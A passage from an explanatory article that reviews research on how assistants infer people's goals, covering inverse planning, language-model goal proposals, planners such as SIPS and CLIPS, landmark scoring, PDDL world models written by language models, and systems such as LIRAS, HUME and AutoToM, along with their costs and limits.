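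In the first test, a person can see from a room that the Chinese restaurant is open. They leave and walk far enough to discover that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then come back and eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that they prefer Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. The combined method gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly. Both had the same 20 hypotheses, so the difference came from how they weighed the evidence rather than how they found the hypotheses.

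A second test depended more on the proposals. Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice and has seen her choose food on four occasions. Alice picked Thai food once. On the other three occasions, illness or a lack of options led her to eat something she didn't especially like. The language model proposed 20 preferences and, for each occasion, six things Alice might do. The combined method assigned a total probability of 37.1% to two of Alice's true preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 4.7% for the direct answer, which mostly favored a preference for plain food. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single story, Alice was also a language model, and her true preferences were among the 20 proposals. Gelpí and colleagues kept the number of hypotheses fixed and suggest revising the list as evidence arrives, as a particle filter does.

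Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, revised the list during a conversation. Their assistant asks a user about a task, such as shopping for a cake, and keeps a list of possible goals in plain English. It scores each goal by telling a language model to play a person with that goal, then checking the probability the model assigns to what the user said. The list also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. If this entry explains the user's words best, the assistant takes this as a sign that the right goal is missing and asks the language model for more goals.

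Suppose the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the user asks for "something refreshing". Neither goal makes those words likely, so the assistant looks for new goals. This check is less useful when a wrong goal happens to fit the request. If the user wants ice cream but asks for "something sweet", cocoa explains the request well enough that the assistant may never add ice cream to the list.

The researchers tested the scoring separately on multiple-choice questions, using 20 goals that always included the right answer. The smaller of their two language models was correct 94.4% of the time without the extra entry and 93.2% with it, so the entry does little harm when the list is complete. The test didn't measure how often the entry detects a missing goal.

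In the full system, another language model played the user. Human raters judged the resulting shopping baskets and robot actions, and did not rate them significantly higher than those from a version that only read the conversation and kept no list of goals. The full system did beat a version that kept the list but questioned the language model directly instead of calculating probabilities.

The same group later stopped using the probability of the user's words. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe users whose goals change as they talk, such as someone who asks for cake ingredients, then a vanilla cake for 12, then no dairy. Because nobody can list such goals in advance, exact inference is intractable. Their assistant instead asks a language model which of two sets of goals is more likely, repeats this for other pairs,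 and ranks the sets by their share of wins. They report better results in shopping, household and coding tasks than with assistants that do not track goals, but make "no claims of optimality or convergence". A share of wins also differs from a posterior, because a set of goals that is only slightly more likely than each of the others could win every comparison and look certain.

Proposing goals from video is even harder. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose up to five intentions from a video and another to choose between them. When the test supplied five possible answers, the second model chose correctly 85% of the time, compared with 78% for people. When the system had to propose its own answers, they scored about 19 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct ones. A smaller model with no special training scored about 20, and did better on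 similarity in meaning, with 41 against 35. These measures are crude, since a correct answer in different words can score badly. Still, the system's advantage over people came from a test that supplied the possible answers.

All of these systems share the weakness that "chump" exposed. They can weigh only the goals that the language model has proposed. If the model proposes the true goal with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of missing it in N attempts is

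(1 − q)ᴺ

If a language model has a 1% chance of proposing the goal on each attempt, 20 attempts will miss it 82% of the time, and it takes about 300 attempts to bring that down to 5%. These figures assume independent attempts, which is unlikely because language models tend to repeat typical answers. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that the model may propose stereotypes. An assistant built this way would work best for people with common goals.

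### What falling prices can buy

Language models are getting much cheaper, which might seem to make long lists affordable. The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how the cost of reaching a given score has changed on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the fall at about 47% per quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this with the price of a $50,000 car falling to $296 in two years.

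In the table-setting example, however, each new kind of item multiplies the number of goals by five. If the assistant used a language model to score every goal, a 13-fold yearly fall in price would let the same budget cover log 13 / log 5 ≈ 1.6 more kinds each year. A budget that initially covered five kinds of tableware would cover about 13 after five years, which is still fewer than many kitchen drawers hold.

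Even that may be optimistic. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, they roughly halved each year. At that rate, the assistant could add one kind of item about every two years. Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. Zhu's figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and it changes considerably without those whose questions may have leaked into training data.

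Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate more tokens as they reason. This matters more for proposing goals, where a model might reason at length about what somebody could want, than for scoring a sentence, which has a fixed length and doesn't require the model to reason first.

Cheaper language models help much more with commands. If each command contains at most four actions, the number of commands grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of salient actions. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, the assistant could handle 56 salient actions instead of 30 on the same budget. But allowing commands to contain up to eight of the 30 actions would increase the list from 31,930 commands to 8.7 million.

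Falling language model prices also help with proposing goals. If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, the assistant could make 260 attempts next year for the price of 20 this year. If the attempts were independent, the probability of missing a goal that has a 1% chance of being proposed per attempt would fall from 82% to 7%, but a goal with a one in 10,000 chance would still be missed 97% of the time. In a system that uses a planner, each of the 260 proposals would also need its own plan, and the price of computing in general has fallen far more slowly than the price of language models.

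## The cost of planning for every candidate goal

A shorter list of goals helps only if the assistant has enough computing time to check each goal on it. The action likelihoods depend on the cost of reaching each goal after every action the speaker could take. With 12 goals and 10 available actions, the planner has to supply 120 costs per step, or 2,400 over 20 steps.

The assistant cannot calculate the cost of reaching every goal in advance, because these costs depend on the current situation. If the speaker follows the predicted route, most of the earlier calculations remain valid. If the speaker turns back to fetch another key, the planner has to calculate new costs from the new position, even for goals the speaker is not pursuing. With 20 goals, Ramírez and Geffner's method needs 40 planner runs for one answer, and updating that answer after each of 30 actions would take 1,200.

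### What the hardness results mean

Each of those runs can be slow. Even classical planning, in which the planner knows the full state of the world and every action's effect is certain, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

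Planning is difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules take a few lines of PDDL, and each extra disc adds little. But the shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and over a billion for 30.

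Goal recognition has the same difficulty. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proves that goal recognition is also PSPACE-complete when the observer compares the optimal plan for each goal with the optimal plan that fits the observed actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that recognising goals by planning is no easier than planning.

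These results concern the hardest problems in PDDL, so no known planner is fast on all of them, but setting a table may not be one of the hard ones. Planners often work well even in very large worlds. One of the 2020 tests of SIPS, the particle filter that later inspired the block-stacking program, used a computer-security world with about 10³⁰ possible states. A planner that repeatedly found optimal plans for all 20 goals in that world examined an average of 52,000 to 76,000 states per episode.

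Inferring a goal demands more of a planner than an everyday task like setting a table, which needs only one reasonable plan. An observer has to estimate the cost of reaching every candidate goal accurately enough to compare them. With β = 1, overestimating the cost of one action by 2 divides its odds relative to the alternatives by e² ≈ 7.4, so a planner that misses a shortcut can make the true goal look unlikely. The lowest-cost plan can also be much harder to find than an adequate one. For example, finding the lowest-cost order in which to collect 16 items from around a house is a version of the travelling salesman problem.

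### Modelling people who plan a little at a time

People infer each other's goals without first finding the best plan for each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built SIPS on the idea that the person acting doesn't find the best plan either. If people look only a short way ahead, an observer who models them accurately can also stop there. The modelled person repeats four steps:

1. They draw a random search budget, which is the number of states they will examine before acting. In the tests, the average was 38.
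2. They search from their current position, favouring states that look close to the goal but sometimes trying others.
3. When the budget runs out, they follow the path to the last state they picked, even if it stops well short of the goal.
4. At the end of that path, or if something unexpected happens, they search again.

Each hypothesis in the particle filter pairs a goal with a partial plan of this kind. While the plan covers the person's next move, the program only has to compare the predicted move with the actual one. It searches again when the plan runs out or the prediction fails, so only a few hypotheses need new planning at any one time.

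Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four domains. In Taxi, a driver carries a passenger across a small grid. Doors, Keys & Gems and Block Words were earlier versions of the gem and spelling games already described. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker tries to steal data or do other damage on up to 10 servers. For comparison, the researchers adapted Ramírez and Geffner's approach into a program that found a new optimal plan for every goal after every action.

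The table shows the results for simulated people who planned imperfectly. "Correct" is the share of episodes in which the true goal had the highest probability three-quarters of the way through. The times include the initial computation, spread over the episode.

| Domain | Goals | Possible states | SIPS: correct | SIPS: seconds per action | Full replanning: correct | Full replanning: seconds per action |
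|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 2.3 | 100% | 7.7 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | About 10⁵ | 70% | 0.9 | 83% | 3.1 |
| Block Words | 5 | About 10⁵ | 97% | 4.4 | 100% | 38.9 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 80% | 26.6 | 100% | 330 |

SIPS was faster than full replanning in every domain, but less accurate. The speed difference was largest in Intrusion Detection, which had the most goals. There, SIPS took almost seven minutes to start and then about four seconds per action, while full replanning took more than five minutes per action throughout.

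Like early inverse planning programs, a third method computed the best action in advance for states across the whole world. It did well in Taxi, which has only 125 states. In Doors, Keys & Gems, it ran for about 55 minutes and still gave all three gems the same probability. In Intrusion Detection, it ran for five hours and its answer was equally uninformative.

The simulated people in the table followed the same planning model that SIPS assumed, which should have favoured SIPS. The researchers also recorded five real people solving 30 problems each. Three-quarters of the way through each problem, SIPS ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% of the time in Block Words. This suggests the model is a fair approximation of how people plan in these games, although five people is a small sample.

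### When the person backtracks or fails

SIPS can recognise a goal from a bad plan, an important advantage that the accuracy figures don't reflect. In one Doors, Keys & Gems episode, the player wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors, but picks up only one key before opening the first door and then has to go back for the second. SIPS initially favours the yellow gem and switches to blue when the player turns back.

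Full replanning also favours yellow at first, but it takes much longer to recover. It reduces a goal's odds for each step the observed route takes beyond the best one. With β = 1, as in this test, a detour of six extra steps divides the odds by e⁶, or about 400. The detour therefore counts heavily against blue even while the player walks towards the key needed to reach it.

In another episode, the player uses their only key on the first door to the blue gem, ignoring two other keys that they would have needed. They can no longer reach any gem. SIPS identifies blue as the goal when the player turns towards the door, and still does after the mistake. Full replanning ends up giving all three gems equal probability because it has no successful plans left to compare. In a similar episode, the player's mistake leaves only the yellow gem within reach, so full replanning infers that yellow was the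 goal. An assistant that made this inference would help with the wrong goal after a mistake, when the person especially needed help.

SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with average human judgments across ten episodes, six of which included notable mistakes. The method that planned for the whole world in advance reached 0.51, even though the researchers let it focus on the states the players would visit. But very few people supplied the judgments (eight according to the main text, five according to the supplement).

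These successes also required more computation than the speed tests. The researchers used 30 hypotheses per goal instead of 10, and added a step that could revive a discarded goal or replan from the point where a prediction had gone wrong. They write that this step is necessary for plans with serious mistakes, but is hard to tune and can slow the program down. The times in the table therefore don't show how quickly SIPS handles someone who keeps making mistakes.

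Since Zhi-Xuan's later versions of SIPS handle at least 10 actions per second, planning time is no longer much of an obstacle for one person in a small world. But a short search works only if the planner can estimate which states are closer to the goal. In the maze games, the researchers used the distance to the goal in squares, ignoring walls. In the other domains, they used an estimate that a program can calculate from any PDDL model.

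### Planning for two

CLIPS searched much further than SIPS because its planner had to divide the work between two players. SIPS attributes human mistakes to ending planning too soon. CLIPS instead assumes that people have a good joint plan but sometimes deviate from it, so it also needed good estimates of the optimal joint plan.

In the gridworld, CLIPS ran a separate search from each state next to the current one, and each search could examine up to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 states. If the speaker can move in four directions or wait, there are five neighbouring states, so the ceiling for a single step, with the 16 combinations of gem and action costs, is

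16 × 5 × 262,144 = 20,971,520

CLIPS used several shortcuts to stay below this ceiling. In the joint plan, the players took turns, so the planner considered five actions at a time instead of 25 combinations. It ignored keys irrelevant to the goal. It also used each search to improve its cost estimates for later ones, and stopped searching when it reached a known path to the goal. With these measures, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that planning ran "in close to real-time for most timesteps". When the assistant was choosing how to help, they reduced the search budget to 2¹⁶ states and set a time limit of 10 seconds.

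Some of these shortcuts depended on the structure of the puzzle. The planner's first estimate of the distance to a gem came from a map of the keys and doors needed to reach it, and a kitchen has no obvious equivalent of that map.

The researchers tried the same search method in VirtualHome but could not find a suitable budget. A large budget caused unpredictable delays, and a small one gave unstable cost estimates, which made the action likelihoods unreliable. They replaced the search with a formula that counted the items still to collect and the movements still to make, which gives a lower bound on the true cost.

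Suppose three plates are on the table. Setting the table for three with plates and cutlery requires six pieces of cutlery, while setting out four plates requires one more plate. If the speaker picks up a fork, the first goal gets closer and the second doesn't, so the program can count the action as evidence for the first goal without searching for a plan. The formula was faster than searching and gave steadier inferences.

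This worked because the household tasks mostly involved bringing items to a table, and the order hardly mattered. A formula for cooking a meal would also have to account for chopping vegetables before frying them, sharing one stove and keeping food warm. Someone would have to write a new formula for each kind of task. The more realistic of the two CLIPS tests therefore avoided the planning problem, and its results do not show that a planner can run fast enough to follow someone doing housework.

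### Scoring goals without a full search

Other researchers have tried to compare goals with little or no search. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, use landmarks, which are facts or actions that every successful plan for a goal must include. To make tea, for example, the water has to get hot at some point, whichever kettle or pan the person uses. The program finds the landmarks for each goal once, then checks how many of them the person has reached:

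score(g) = landmarks of g reached so far / all landmarks of g

Pereira and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The person moves D from B to the tabletop, moves E from A onto D, and picks up R. The table shows a simplified count, assuming that the word must stand on the tabletop.

| Word | Landmarks | Reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
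| RED | D on table, E in hand, E on D, R in hand, R on E | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| BED | D on table, E in hand, E on D, B in hand, B on E | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| SAD | D on table, E in hand, A in hand, A on D, S in hand, S on A | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

Moving E also counts towards SAD because E was on top of A. Before the person picked up R, RED and BED were tied. Since a landmark shared by every goal cannot distinguish between them, Pereira and colleagues also developed a version that gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share.

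Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but a program can find many of them quickly by ignoring anything that actions undo. After that, the work grows only in proportion to the number of goals, landmarks and observed actions. Gusmão and colleagues tested the landmark method in four domains, with an average of about 14 goals per problem. It averaged 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per problem, depending on the domain and how much of the plan was observed. The true goal was among its top choices 45% of the time when it had 10% of the person's actions, and 99% of the time when it had all of them.

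Landmarks would be harder to use in CLIPS, however, because a landmark score is not a likelihood. Someone would have to decide how much more probable the actions are under a goal with a score of 0.80 than under one with 0.60 before combining the scores with the probability of the speaker's words. The score also ignores detours. When the dot in Baker and colleagues' maze skipped the shortcut to goal B, people thought B less likely, but B's landmark score would have stayed the same. Landmarks also provide less evidence when there are many ways to reach a goal, because the plans have fewer steps in common. The method would therefore have less evidence in a well-equipped kitchen than in a maze of locked doors.

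Using landmarks as a filter is safer. The program discards goals whose landmarks fit the actions poorly, then runs a full planner on the rest. Pereira and colleagues designed this kind of filter for methods such as Ramírez and Geffner's. It reduces the number of planning problems, but it could discard the true goal if the person has reached few of its landmarks.

Meneguzzi and colleagues keep the costs but simplify the calculation. Their program estimates how many times each action must occur in a plan, without working out the order. It finds the lowest-cost set of counts that satisfies certain constraints, such as "at least one of these actions must occur" for a landmark. Further constraints make the counts fit the observed actions. The result is a lower bound on the cost of any plan that fits what the person did. Adding constraints generally raised the estimated costs of wrong goals more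 than those of right ones, which made the goals easier to tell apart.

This is an automatic counterpart to the formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote by hand for VirtualHome, and they suggest trying general-purpose lower bounds next. An automatic bound could remove the need to write a new formula for each domain. But a lower bound can fall far below the true cost when the order of actions matters, and such errors directly affect the likelihoods.

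### Asking a language model what a person would do

A system can also avoid searching while the person waits, either by moving the planning computation into training, as MindZero does, or by using a language model to predict what people with each goal would do. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) uses a language model in a construction study to avoid solving a separate decision problem for every goal the human might have.

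In the study, a person and a robot arm built a structure from nine coloured pieces in a space four cells wide, deep and high. They worked from different sides, and each had a private picture of how the structure should look from that side. The finished structure had to match both pictures, so the robot had to infer what the person's picture showed. They could also talk to each other.

The robot considered four possible pictures, including a decoy that no participant received. For each picture, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano predicted what a person trying to match it would do. The model then compared its predictions with the person's actual moves, and the robot used the results in place of the action likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Language models also planned the robot's moves, and an ordinary program rejected physically impossible ones, such as placing a piece in mid-air.

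Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot, in random order. One version used the full system, another left out the inference about the person's picture, and the third had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) while practising with another program. The students' average trust score was 68.6 before the experiment.

| Robot | Participants who finished | Average steps | Average trust afterwards |
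|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5 of 5 | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 5 of 5 | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 of 5 | 10.2 | 57.1 |

The average probability of the correct picture started at 25% and rose after each of the two updates that the robot usually had time to make. This is encouraging, but a sample of five people is too small to establish that goal inference saved 1.2 steps. Mangalindan and colleagues report no significance tests. Even if all five participants had needed fewer steps with goal inference, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. The difference of 3.8 points in trust is even harder to interpret, because participants knew the task better each time they rated a robot.

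The reinforcement-learning robot frustrated people, and four of the five gave up. But it probably failed more because its partners were unfamiliar than because it didn't infer their goals. In simulations, two reinforcement-learning programs finished the task together in all 10 attempts, while a reinforcement-learning program paired with a language model never did. Two language models finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

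None of the three robots used a planner to calculate the likelihoods, so the study doesn't show whether the language model's predictions were as good as a planner's, or how much time they saved. The predictions might be better in some ways, since a language model has learned from descriptions of what people do, and its predictions don't have to be based on people taking the most efficient route. But the model could also predict impossible moves for the person, because the program that checked the robot's moves did not check those predictions.

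The approach still requires a prediction for every goal at each update. Four goals are manageable, but the 3,124 possible table settings in the earlier example would need 3,124 predictions. An assistant could make fewer predictions by having a language model propose the goals, as Gelpí and colleagues did, but it would then rely on that model both to propose the right goal and to predict how a person would pursue it.

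## Writing the world model by hand or with a language model

Somebody has to describe a world before a planner can plan in it. CLIPS uses one hand-written description for the maze puzzle and another for the household tasks, and neither would help an assistant in a garden or an office. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) observe that every probabilistic model of how people reason about each other's minds covers "a particular agent engaged in a particular task". For example, a model of someone walking through a maze includes the fact that walls are solid, and a model of someone playing tic-tac-toe includes the rules of the game.

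### What a new domain requires

The table lists what someone would have to write to set up a system like CLIPS in a new kitchen.

| Part | Example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and their types | plate1 is a plate | No plan or command can involve the object |
| Facts that can be true | plate1 is in cupboard2; plate1 is clean | Clean and dirty plates look the same |
| Actions | Pick up, put down, open | No plan includes the action |
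| Possible goals | Three plates on the table | The goal can never gain any probability |
| Costs | Picking something up costs more than a step | Sensible behaviour can look wasteful |
| Actions worth mentioning | Fetching a plate, but not walking to it | Requests for the action match no command |
| Example translations | A command paired with an English request | The language model has no guide to how commands become requests |

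The actions take the most care. This one lets a person or robot pick something up:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?who - agent ?thing - item ?spot - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?who ?spot) (at ?thing ?spot)
                     (hand-empty ?who))
  :effect       (and (holding ?who ?thing)
                     (not (at ?thing ?spot))
                     (not (hand-empty ?who))))
```

- The first line names the action.
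- The parameters line lists what the action involves: an agent, an item and a place. The words beginning with question marks are blanks that the planner fills in, so one definition covers every plate and every cupboard.
- The precondition, which takes up two lines, allows the action only if the agent and the item are in the same place and the agent's hand is empty.
- The first line of the effect says that the agent is now holding the item.
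- The next line says that the item is no longer where it was. Without it, the plate would be in the cupboard and in the agent's hand at the same time.
- The last line says that the agent's hand is no longer empty.

If the author forgets the last line, the planner still runs, but an agent can now pick up any number of things at once. The most efficient way to set a table for three is then to take all three plates in one trip. When a real person carries one plate to the table, meaning to come back for the others, the assistant infers that they probably want only one.

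More detailed worlds also need more definitions. In the format that LIRAS uses (the 2025 system that matched people's judgments in the reusable-key maze), an action whose cost depends on the terrain needs a separate definition for each type of terrain. Moving in four directions over two types of terrain therefore requires eight definitions.

### When the speaker mentions something the model lacks

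Suppose the kitchen model represents plates and bowls but not temperature, and the speaker says "Can you warm the plates?" No command mentions warming, but the language model still assigns the sentence some probability under every command. The numbers below are invented.

| Command | Probability of "Can you warm the plates?" | Probability of "Can you get the plates?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the plates | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
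| Fetch the bowls | 0.00000001 | 0.001 |
| Posterior for plates, with equal priors | 99% | 99% |

The posteriors are identical because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the likelihoods. The assistant brings cold plates, and its stated confidence does not indicate that it misunderstood the request.

The unscaled likelihoods do contain a warning, because the sentence about warming is improbable under every command. The "Unspecified Goal" that Ma and colleagues added to their list uses this kind of warning. But a long or oddly worded request for something ordinary is also improbable, so the assistant would need to know how improbable a normal request can be.

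Actions outside the model cause a different problem. If the speaker lights a candle and the model doesn't include that action, the planner cannot compute how likely it is under any goal. The programmer has to decide in advance whether the assistant should ignore such an action or treat it as the most similar one in the model.

### Having a language model write the description

A language model could write the world model from a description in plain English, leaving the inference to the planner and Bayes' rule. Ying, Collins and colleagues tried this in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), using short stories about a game show. In each story, a player called Alice heads for a gold, silver or bronze trophy on an obstacle course, and some trophies are behind locked doors.

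NIPE prompted GPT-3.5 with two or three worked examples to turn each sentence into code. A sentence such as "The silver trophy is behind 1 door" became a constraint on the map, and a sentence about which keys fit which doors became a PDDL action. The program then generated a map that satisfied the constraints, used a planner to find the lowest cost of reaching each trophy, and calculated the posterior.

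In one story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. People and NIPE inferred that she wanted the bronze, because she had walked past the silver. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the silver when asked directly.

Across 18 stories, NIPE's answers correlated at 0.927 with the average ratings of 46 people, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had particular trouble with an unusual rule that a key opened only doors of a different colour. NIPE turned the rule into a precondition, and the planner followed it.

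The researchers had still designed most of the world themselves. They wrote the program that generated valid maps and took the worked examples from the same game. GPT-3.5 only had to fill in the details of a kind of world the system already covered.

### From stories to pictures

LIRAS, which Ying, Truong and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the language model more of the work. Its inputs are written instructions, a question and the frames of an animation. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model that can read images, in three ways:

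1. The model writes the PDDL types, facts and actions from the instructions.
2. It writes a settings file with the possible goals, the possible action costs, and what the person in the animation can see.
3. It examines each square of each frame and writes down what is there. An ordinary program then works out which action led from one frame to the next.

A planner and Bayes' rule produce the answer, which can be probabilities for the person's goals or beliefs, or an estimate of their preferences or costs.

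The researchers used the same prompts for three families of gridworld. In the first, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck and can't see every truck from the start. In the second, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and can collect packages on the way. The third is the maze of doors, keys and gems, with several sets of rules. There were 235 test items in all.

The table shows how closely each system's answers correlated with people's. The middle column shows a version where Gemini wrote the same world model but answered the question itself, without the planner or Bayes' rule.

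| Test | LIRAS | Gemini writes the model and answers | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gems: ordinary rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
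| Gems: keys fit other colours | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

A small language model could therefore write a usable world model, but it could not reason well with that model without explicit inference. LIRAS's advantage over o3 is less consistent. LIRAS did much better on the food trucks and the value of packages, but o3 had slightly higher correlations in three of the nine tests, and newer models might do better still.

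These worlds were also unusually easy to describe. Researchers had already modelled the original versions by hand, and the instructions stated all the rules. The LIRAS researchers added a list of the available actions and the grid size. They acknowledge that people can often work out unstated rules, such as that nobody can walk through a building, while LIRAS needs them stated.

LIRAS also does a limited check of its own code, discarding any description that fails to run and asking Gemini for another. This catches a missing bracket, but it wouldn't catch the missing line in the pick-up action, because the code runs without it. The researchers saw little variation in meaning among the descriptions that ran, which they attribute to how fully the instructions specified each world. A request in somebody's kitchen would specify much less.

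### Writing descriptions of larger worlds

Newer language models write PDDL much more reliably. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), the strongest models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, could write a complete PDDL description from text, but Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters could not. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues then tested the effect of making the worlds bigger.

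Their first test used piles of 5 to 100 blocks. The researchers supplied the actions, and the language model had to write down the objects, the starting position and the goal. Gemini 3 Flash made no errors, even with 100 blocks. An older model, Qwen2.5-Coder, was right more than 70% of the time with up to 80 blocks but only 30% of the time with 100. When the researchers gave it one sentence at a time, its accuracy returned to 100%. Writing the description was much easier than solving the problem. When the same models had to produce the plan themselves, none was right more than about 20% of the time with 30 blocks.

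In that test, each fact in the English text corresponded to one line of PDDL. People usually describe large worlds more briefly. A sentence such as "all the even-numbered blocks are in one stack" can stand for thousands of lines, and the model has to get every one right. If it writes each line correctly with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, the probability of a perfect description is

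0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 for 100 lines, and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 1,000 lines

With brief descriptions, even the best models sometimes lost more than half their accuracy. They held up better in a domain about serving sandwiches to children. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80% and 90% there with 300 children, but neither could complete the task with 1,000.

Jiang and colleagues largely solved this problem by asking the language model for a short Python program that generates the PDDL. The program can describe 1,000 blocks with a loop, so it stays about the same length however large the world is. With this method, the best models' accuracy did not fall as the problems grew.

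Length is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to writing a world model, if somebody can describe the world in words. But the planner became the bottleneck because it often timed out or crashed on the larger problems, so the researchers graded the descriptions by comparing them with the correct ones instead of running the planner on them. An inverse planner would have to solve such a problem for every candidate goal.

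The tests also started with a complete description of the situation and a fixed set of actions. An assistant in someone's kitchen would have to build such a description from what it can see.

### Robots that fill gaps in the model

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a robot system that starts with an incomplete model and adds to it. HUME turns an instruction such as "Deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table" into a formal goal and looks for anything in the goal that the model lacks. A language model then guesses the missing facts, for example that there is a drink in the fridge and that it contains no sugar, and suggests how to check each guess.

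The planner may use these guesses, but it incurs a large penalty for relying on one the robot has not checked, so it tends to schedule the checks early. In the drink task, the robot opened the fridge, picked up a drink and found it was the wrong kind. The language model made a new guess, and the robot found the right drink on the kitchen island.

HUME can also learn what an action does. A humanoid robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds, without knowing how much time each button press added. It guessed 10 seconds, pressed the button, saw the display go up by 5 seconds, and corrected its model.

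The researchers tested HUME on eight tasks in simulated houses and five in a real home, with three attempts at each real task. It succeeded more often than both systems that could not extend their models and systems that treated every guess as a fact. To test only the planning, the researchers retried failed movements and put dropped objects back where they belonged.

HUME would solve part of the problem posed by "Can you warm the plates?" From the word "warm", the system would detect that its model has no such property and look for a way to produce it. But Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction names every missing concept. If someone carries a chair towards a door and says "Can you give me a hand?", nothing in the request indicates that chairs can prop doors open.

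Uncertainty about the world also takes more computation to handle when the assistant has to infer a goal. If the assistant has 10 unchecked guesses, each true or false, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible worlds. With 12 candidate goals, exact inference would require solving 12,288 planning problems. HUME avoids this by planning as if its guesses will turn out to be true, and trying again if they don't. That suits a robot carrying out its own plan, because a wrong guess soon becomes obvious, but an observer is less likely to notice one. If the assistant wrongly believes the mugs are in the left cupboard, someone who goes to the right cupboard for a mug will seem to want something else.

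### Inference without a planner

AutoToM removes the formal world model altogether. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, kept Bayes' rule but had a language model supply everything that goes into it. No planner calculates costs, and nobody writes any PDDL. The system answers a question about someone's mind in five steps:

1. The language model reads an account of the episode and extracts the situation, the person's actions and anything they said.
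2. It chooses which hidden variables matter, such as the person's goal, what they have seen and what they believe.
3. It proposes a few possible values for each variable.
4. It estimates the probabilities that link the variables, such as how likely the person would be to take this action with this goal and this belief. An ordinary program combines them using Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another variable or looks further back in the episode, and repeats the calculation.

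AutoToM decides whether a change is worthwhile by giving each version of the model a score:

U = −H − 0.02 × n, where H = −Σ p · ln p

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures its uncertainty, and n is the number of hidden variables. The score is highest when the answer has little uncertainty and the model has few hidden variables.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model includes what Kavya has seen and what she believes, but not what she does next. It gives each answer a probability of 50%, so H = 0.693 and U = −0.733. Adding her goal, a beautiful bouquet, lets the system take her action into account. She is unlikely to use roses she believes are damaged, so the probability that she believes they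 are fresh rises to 97%. H falls to 0.135 and U rises to −0.195.

AutoToM looks further back in the episode only if the score is below −0.693, the score for two equally likely answers before the complexity penalty. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, it can therefore stop once one answer reaches a probability of about 67%.

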